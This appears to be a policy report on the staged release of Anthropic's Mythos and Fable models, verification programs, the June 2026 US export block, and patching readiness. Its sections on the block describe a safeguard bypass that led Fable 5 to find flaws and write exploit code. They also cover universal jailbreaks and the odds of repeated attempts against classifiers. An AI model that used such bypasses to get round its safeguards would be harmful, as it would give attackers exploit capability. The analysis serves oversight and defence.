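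### The public release of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to existing Mythos Preview users, with some safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and pass risky ones to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) gives an example from Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic. If a college student asks Fable 5 for help finding flaws in software, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

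Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It called making safeguards both strong and precise a major challenge. Anthropic seems to have made Fable 5's safeguards strong by giving up some precision. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Penn said that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. In the system card, its technical report on the two models, Anthropic called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

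The classifiers' imprecision affected security professionals most. Anthropic estimated that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but CovertSwarm, a company that tests clients' security, objected in *Claude Fable 5* that for people in its business, "that 5% is the job."

Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended both models on US government orders. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that users could bypass the safeguards, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Fable 5 returned after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks.

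The AI critic Gary Marcus took the June release as evidence that the earlier warnings had been publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compares them to OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, which Amodei and Jack Clark helped write before they moved to Anthropic. One difference is that Glasswing members were using Mythos to fix software before the public release, and nobody used GPT-2 that way while OpenAI withheld it. The public version of Mythos was also meant to refuse hacking work. Marcus's complaint would be stronger if its safeguards were easy to bypass, because Anthropic would then have released the ability it had warned about.

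### How long Anthropic held Mythos back

The claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months comes from an October 21 post on X by Amodei, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's response to a controversy over a leaked AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the post, in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. One was to wait until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place, to release Mythos-class models it had had since February. He thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

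An earlier document, the Mythos Preview system card, supports the February date. A passage reproduced in *joanv's shortform* puts the first internal use of an early version on February 24, 15 weeks before the release of Fable 5. But Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so some of those 15 weeks probably went into ordinary development that Anthropic would have done anyway.

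Outside defenders had less time than that. Many launch partners had already used the model for several weeks by April 7, nine weeks before Fable 5 came out, while the organizations Anthropic announced on June 2 had one week. Defenders kept their advantage over attackers after Fable 5's release on June 9 because it was designed to block the work attackers wanted. Anthropic also never published the weights, so the defenders' head start would end only when attackers found a substitute or a way around the safeguards.

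Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gave up. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, acknowledges that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but at other times doesn't, or has little choice.

### From Glasswing to a verification program

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April, at first for security professionals whose work was blocked by the safeguards on its weaker models. On August 21, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 more widely, but indirectly. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the model was available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, and would soon be part of other companies' defensive tools. A list of flaws in a customer's own code is harder to misuse than direct access to a model that will attempt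 any task. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

On September 1 Anthropic announced that vetted users would get the next version, Mythos 5.1, through the cyber program and a similar one for life scientists. Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 were identical apart from their safeguards. On October 6 Anthropic divided the cyber program into three tiers, all including Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

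| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

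Individuals prove their identity with a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations provide their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they must also show evidence of experience, such as a testing accreditation, and attest that they run background checks and use only devices they control. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government and moved existing Glasswing members into that tier.

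Some of these rules guard more against credential theft than against dishonest applicants, since a hacker who steals an approved user's credentials gets the same access. For example, Defense Access requires organizations to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let their software use the model, and from December 15 it no longer allows such long-lived keys. Anthropic tightened the security requirements while admitting more people.

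### Vetting more users, blocking fewer requests, and releasing weights

The risk grows with the number of users a company approves. Suppose one approved user in 1,000 is dangerous, because of bad intentions or a stolen account. A program with 200 users has about an 18% chance of including at least one dangerous user, and a program with 10,000 users is practically certain to. A large program therefore has to rely less on choosing users and more on monitoring what they do. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

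A company can also block fewer requests from all users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

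The number of blocks can't confirm that. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 cybersecurity requests, 50 of them dangerous, and Fable 5.2 would block only 400. If those 400 included all 50 dangerous requests, Anthropic would have made its classifiers more precise, and legitimate users would have benefited at no extra risk. If they included only 20, the new version would have let 30 dangerous requests through. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous requests each version catches. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release, but the claim about the safeguards is Anthropic's own.

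Anthropic can reverse both kinds of relaxation by closing an account or restoring a stricter classifier. Publishing the weights would permanently remove both controls. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the weights of these models, so their experience is little help in judging when a company could safely do so.

On November 30 Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026). The same day, Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

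Some coverage confused this pause with another delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, put the release pause at six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the six-week delay applies to early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company postponed from November to January. The release pause ends when Anthropic decides that the classifiers are good enough. Fable 5 met that standard in June, but a stronger model needs stronger safeguards, so Anthropic has to decide again for each one.

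### OpenAI's cyber models and Astra

OpenAI adopted a similar policy in the spring. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30. OpenAI had just criticized Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline the newsletter cites. The restriction was part of an existing program, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI later launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went to a large group of partners, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*. By June, according to Axios, vetted researchers and organizations could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards to hunt for bugs, study malware and work out how attacks had been carried out.

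In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. OpenAI released it to selected organizations on September 3 and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, so the public waited far less for Astra than for a Mythos-class model. But the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

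Astra's "Critical" rating describes what the model can do, which is a reason to restrict it. But OpenAI can't tell from the rating when to relax the restriction, because it doesn't measure how well hospitals or power companies could withstand an attack.

### The reasons for each step

Anthropic explained its decisions in more detail than OpenAI did.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's decision | Main reason it gave |
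|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Give Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations | Similar abilities would soon spread, and defenders had to act first |
| June 2 | Add about 150 organizations | Competitors would probably have similar models in 6–12 months |
| June 9 | Release Fable 5 to the public | Stronger safeguards were in place |
| August 21 | Offer Mythos 5 through Claude Security | More teams needed its help with defense |
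| October 6 | Open three tiers of verified access | Qualified professionals needed advanced abilities and fewer blocks |
| November | Block fewer requests in Fable 5.2 | The safeguards remained as robust |
| November 30 | Pause general release of new frontier models | The classifiers were not good enough for stronger models |

Anthropic expanded public access when it considered its safeguards ready, and expanded vetted users' access because they needed it. It did not justify any of these steps by saying that the world's defenses had become good enough, and it tied none of them to a published measure of defensive readiness. It published counts of the flaws that Glasswing members had found, but didn't promise to widen access once they had fixed a certain number. Shortly before releasing Fable 5, it said that defenders were struggling to keep up with patching.

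Safeguards are a reasonable condition for opening access to a hosted model, because they apply to everyone who uses it. But they don't stop attackers who use another company's model. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. A hospital with unpatched software is vulnerable to attackers using GLM-5.3, however good Fable's classifiers are.

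Anthropic has not cited GLM-5.3 as a reason for opening the three tiers that same month, though a rival model that attackers can download weakens the case for keeping Mythos from small defenders. Commercial motives may have mattered too. Axios pointed out that selective access lets both companies earn money from their most dangerous models while limiting who uses them. Anthropic doesn't seem to have charged extra for restricted access, at least by November, when Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 had the same standard price.

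### Large firms first

Critics were also uneasy that two companies could choose which defenders got the best tools. In June Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had no timeline for a formal program to give others the unrestricted models. A small security firm that can't use the best model may lose customers to a large one that can, and a small company with unusual software may have nobody to check the software.

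Anthropic's main answer was that it had started with software that everyone shares. When the maintainers of Linux or a popular browser fix a flaw, the fix also protects people outside Glasswing. This is a good reason to admit the Linux Foundation before a small firm, but those fixes don't help a business with a flaw in its own ordering system. For the organizations still waiting, Anthropic pointed to Claude Security, which then used its public models, and offered trusted security teams the tools it had built for Glasswing members. From April, open-source maintainers could apply for access to Mythos Preview.

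The verification programs are a fuller answer. OpenAI's program accepted individual researchers as well as companies, and Liu, a technology blogger, enrolled in it. AppSec Santa describes its writer being blocked by Claude one morning and approved by Anthropic's program that afternoon, although in the spring that program did not yet include Mythos. Since October, small testing firms without the usual accreditations have been able to apply for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. High demand has pushed reviews for that tier beyond the two-week target.

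Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Researchers had made a similar proposal for a neutral board to choose who could study unreleased models. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides who gets access, with the US government involved in the highest tier.

Access to Mythos in October helped defenders less than access in April, because most of their head start was gone. If GLM-5.3 counts as a substitute, the first Glasswing members had at most about six months before attackers caught up. If defenders need five months on average to deploy their repairs, as Commey assumes, those members had at best a 71% chance of finishing in time. The organizations that joined in June had at most four months and a chance of about 57%. An independent researcher who first got Mythos in October had no head start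 over an attacker able to run GLM-5.3.

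## The US government's June 2026 block on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic itself decided when to hold back Mythos Preview and when to release Fable 5 to the public. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted it and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order that sets up a voluntary review of new models |
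| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
| June 18 | Four members of Congress ask what would end the restriction |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
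| June 26 | The department lets approved organizations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the restriction |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

### The order of June 12

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main supplier of cloud computing, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

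The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

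The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that night.

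A restriction aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, including the vetted defenders using Mythos 5. Rozenshtein pointed out that limits on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### Export controls on a hosted model

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public comment. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

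Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers behind the letter. A 2018 law lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain a product. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

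Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries is a strange basis for barring foreigners everywhere. It also raises a more basic objection, that using a hosted model may not involve an export at all, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Since 2009, the department had held that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

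The department could reply that foreign companies might distill the model from its answers. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct part of a program's source code from the finished program, and the export rules still do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of that code. According to Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly. The customer that sued on June 23, a company with employees in Canada, also argued that the order exceeded the government's authority.

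The letter set no end date for the license requirement, which applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a license but not what it would have to do to get the requirement removed. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked him for the criteria, the timeline and the name of whoever would decide. Officials had already given Anthropic an informal condition at the talks on June 15, where they were willing to let Fable 5 return if Anthropic dealt with the bypass, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

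### How dangerous the bypass was

Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and Lutnick warned in his letter that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the federal testing body (S&P Global, 2026).

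Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials also worried about Mythos because they thought Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. This helps explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards made little difference to the danger from Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's users already worked with fewer safeguards.

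Many security experts thought the bypass was trivial. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restriction.

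Anthropic's tests supported Stamos's view. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. The marginal risk was close to zero, judging by what the Amazon researchers obtained.

But the researchers' results don't show everything someone could have done with the bypass. Officials could reasonably fear that a skilled attacker would extend it to the abilities that made Mythos unusual. Whether that fear was justified depends on which abilities the bypass could unlock. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company conceded that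 someone would probably find one eventually.

Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein also noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit a new model, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

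### What changed before the models returned

Mythos 5 was restored first, although it was the more dangerous model, because the government could choose who used it. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, all of them American. Lutnick wrote that these partners had appropriate safeguards in place, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, and foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 at the end of the month.

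Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% measures only how well Fable 5 resists this technique. An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many times they can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is one reason Anthropic does not rely on classifiers alone. It can also close the account of a customer who keeps trying.

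The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and says the Amazon technique only got answers within that margin. The fix made Fable 5 less useful for everyday work to block answers that, according to Anthropic, were also available from other models.

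CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the safeguards that prompted the order had already impressed the government's own testers, and it is harder to see what level of protection would have prevented it.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

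The restriction ended because Anthropic changed a safeguard and made commitments that satisfied officials. Neither side cited any improvement in society's defenses, such as hospitals or power companies patching their software. Vetted defenders had lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, so the order interrupted some of the work that a restriction is supposed to leave time for.

The government also faced strong pressure to end the block quickly. Anthropic was losing the use of its best models while preparing to go public, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A small group of excluded users would have had much less influence.

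Anthropic could also meet the condition, because officials accepted a fix to a known technique. If they had demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, Fable 5 might never have returned, since Anthropic and Reddie both consider that standard unattainable. To make such decisions more consistent, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. Scores would depend on how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could learn the method. Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. Like OpenAI's "Critical" rating, such a scale could help officials decide when to block a model, but it doesn't measure how ready defenders are.

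### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26, after showing it to the government for about a month. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer or that only about 20 would have access at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

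OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not reach the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially if combined with other tools, and used the preview for further testing. The government supported a wider release as long as the tests raised no new concerns. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, after 13 days.

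OpenAI accepted the arrangement reluctantly. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* argues that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

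Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that political appointees were choosing companies one at a time, without a law or any oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI had already drawn criticism for deciding which defenders got their best models. Moving the decision to the government addresses the complaint that private companies have too much power, but excluded applicants still have no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal.

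### The 30-day review

The executive order of June 2 was meant to provide a more regular process. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before they give it to other partners. Officials can test the model and help choose trusted partners for early access. The order also set up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities and directed agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities by August.

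Participation is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require a license or advance approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic.

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol followed the order's outline more closely, with about a month of government previews and then access for selected partners. But the 30-day limit applies only to the government's review, and the order as described doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model. For Sol, exclusive access lasted 13 days and ended because OpenAI and the government were satisfied with the tests.

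In July Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward if the review was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's process. A developer may therefore decline the review but risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and since October it has worked with officials to review applications for its highest tier of cyber access.

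Kessler expected the government to write more rules for releasing frontier models, but he told the committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control listing the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a license, but not when the government would stop requiring one.

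## Patching Firefox and other critical software while models improve

Neither Anthropic nor the US government relaxed a restriction in 2026 because defenders had become ready. If readiness were the condition, the obvious test for hacking would be whether critical software is patched. Anthropic and Mozilla publish some counts of flaws, but the number of known flaws depends on the model used to find them, and a better model arrives every few months.

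### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is close to a best case for patching, because Mozilla has a paid security team and the browser updates itself. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. Its early experiments using models such as GPT-4 to review code produced too many false alarms to be practical. Results improved once engineers put newer models in a harness, software that lets a model write a test case, run it against the browser and check whether the suspected bug is real.

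The first large batch of bug reports came from Anthropic in February 2026. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws among more than 100 bugs, and that Mozilla mobilized several engineering teams as if for an emergency. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed most of the issues in Firefox 148 and left the rest for later versions. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that its engineers then found dozens more flaws themselves.

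In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, including some that outside researchers, other models and older tools had found. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla shipped the Firefox 150 fixes within eight weeks of Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview.

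The jump from 22 to 271 reflects changes at Mozilla as well as better models. Mozilla had by then built its own harness and connected it to the system its engineers use to remove duplicates, assign bugs and release fixes. An attacker usually couldn't take over a computer with just one of the 180 high-severity flaws, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few privileges, and getting out usually requires combining several flaws. Mozilla assumes that each flaw could be exploitable and doesn't check whether it is.

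Mozilla said in May that it had not found all the flaws in Firefox. In November, its engineer Brian Grinstead described a year of scanning with successive Claude models. He said in Anthropic's release announcement for Mythos 5.2 that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security.

Both statements can be true, because each fix leaves fewer flaws in the old code while a better model can find a larger share of those that remain. But Grinstead gave no absolute counts, and a rise from 10 flaws to 20 would mean something quite different from a rise from 200 to 400. The two scanning campaigns may also have covered different code.

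### How readiness can fall when nobody does worse

Suppose one generation of models can find 1,000 flaws in a country's critical software, and the software's makers fix 900 of them. If readiness is the share of findable flaws that the makers have fixed, it is 90%. The next generation can find the same 1,000 flaws and another 600. Readiness falls to 900/1,600, or 56%, even though the makers did no worse than before.

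The 600 flaws already existed, but they become more dangerous once attackers can find them too. As long as attackers have only the older model, readiness against them is still 90%. Restricting the new model is supposed to give the makers time to fix the 600 flaws before attackers get a model that can find them.

Whether readiness recovers permanently depends on how many new flaws each later generation of models makes findable. Both cases in the table assume that software makers fix 90% of the open flaws before the next generation appears. In the first case, each generation makes fewer new flaws findable than the last. In the second, the total number of findable flaws grows by 60% with each generation.

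| Model generation | Newly findable flaws, dwindling | Readiness when the model appears | Newly findable flaws, growing | Readiness when the model appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 600 | 56% | 600 | 56% |
| Third | 200 | 85% | 960 | 60% |
| Fourth | 60 | 95% | 1,536 | 60% |

In the growing case, the makers raise readiness to about 96% before each new model appears, and then it drops to 60% again. They fix more flaws each time, but readiness never peaks any higher. Grinstead's doubling resembles the growing case, while his "fewer, subtler bugs" resemble the dwindling one, so Firefox's record doesn't yet show which case is more accurate.

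### Glasswing's counts

Most software lacks a staff like Mozilla's. In its May 22 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but it did not say how many the partners had fixed in total. Anthropic has better documented its own scans of open-source software, and it maintains a public dashboard of the findings (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the figures from May.

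| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates by November, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

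In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon because its reports were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period. Even if all 629 patches in the later counts were for flaws reported by May 22, about 61% of those flaws still had no known patch 164 days later. Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported had patches at the time, so that average presumably covers only the quickest fixes.

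The real record may be somewhat better. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the patch. Some reports describe real bugs that a maintainer reasonably decides not to fix. Others are mistaken, and by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check.

Outsiders have had trouble verifying the figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data fishy and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the dashboard with the detailed ledger behind it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, against 421 on the dashboard. Of the flaws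 that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity still considers AI very valuable for finding flaws.

Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. Anthropic says this is because a company can change its own code directly, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

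### From a released patch to an installed one

A patch protects a computer only once it is installed. Firefox installs patches for its users, and Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Mozilla still usually keeps the details of a fixed flaw private for several months, because attackers could use them against people who have not updated.

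Patch installation is much harder to track elsewhere. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. Mosk couldn't observe whether users had installed patches for the Glasswing firms' software. Landolt and colleagues allow nine weeks for installation in their game, but that figure is an assumption. The industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, which is only a rough allowance for users to update.

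Slow updates matter more the sooner attackers can exploit the flaw, which they often work out from the patch. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the number of browser users who haven't installed an update halves every three days, while the number of hospitals that haven't updated a device halves every 180 days.

| Time attackers need after the patch | Browsers still vulnerable | Hospital devices still vulnerable |
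|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.1% | 89% |
| 7 days | 20% | 97% |

Anthropic expects models like Mythos to shorten the time attackers need to exploit a vulnerability, so even software that updates itself will have to update faster. Otherwise, browsers like Firefox would lose much of the advantage they get from automatic updates. Faster attacks would change little for hospitals, whose systems were already exposed.

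Hospital devices and industrial controls can remain unpatched for years. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended. They want these organizations, as well as technology companies, to have AI-assisted security testing. When a patch can't be installed soon, operators can still add other protections, such as stronger logins, safer default settings and logging to detect break-ins.

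Abandoned open-source code may have nobody to write the patch. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, leaving about 29% without a reply. Some of those maintainers are probably busy, and a few may have fixed the flaw without answering. But if a project has no active maintainer, the organizations that use its code have to repair it themselves, replace it or do without it. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Jacobs reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warned that many open-source maintainers have neither access to the best models nor the capacity to act on what they find. Large companies can find the people, and executives at some of them told Holley they expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months.

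### Whether the flaws run out

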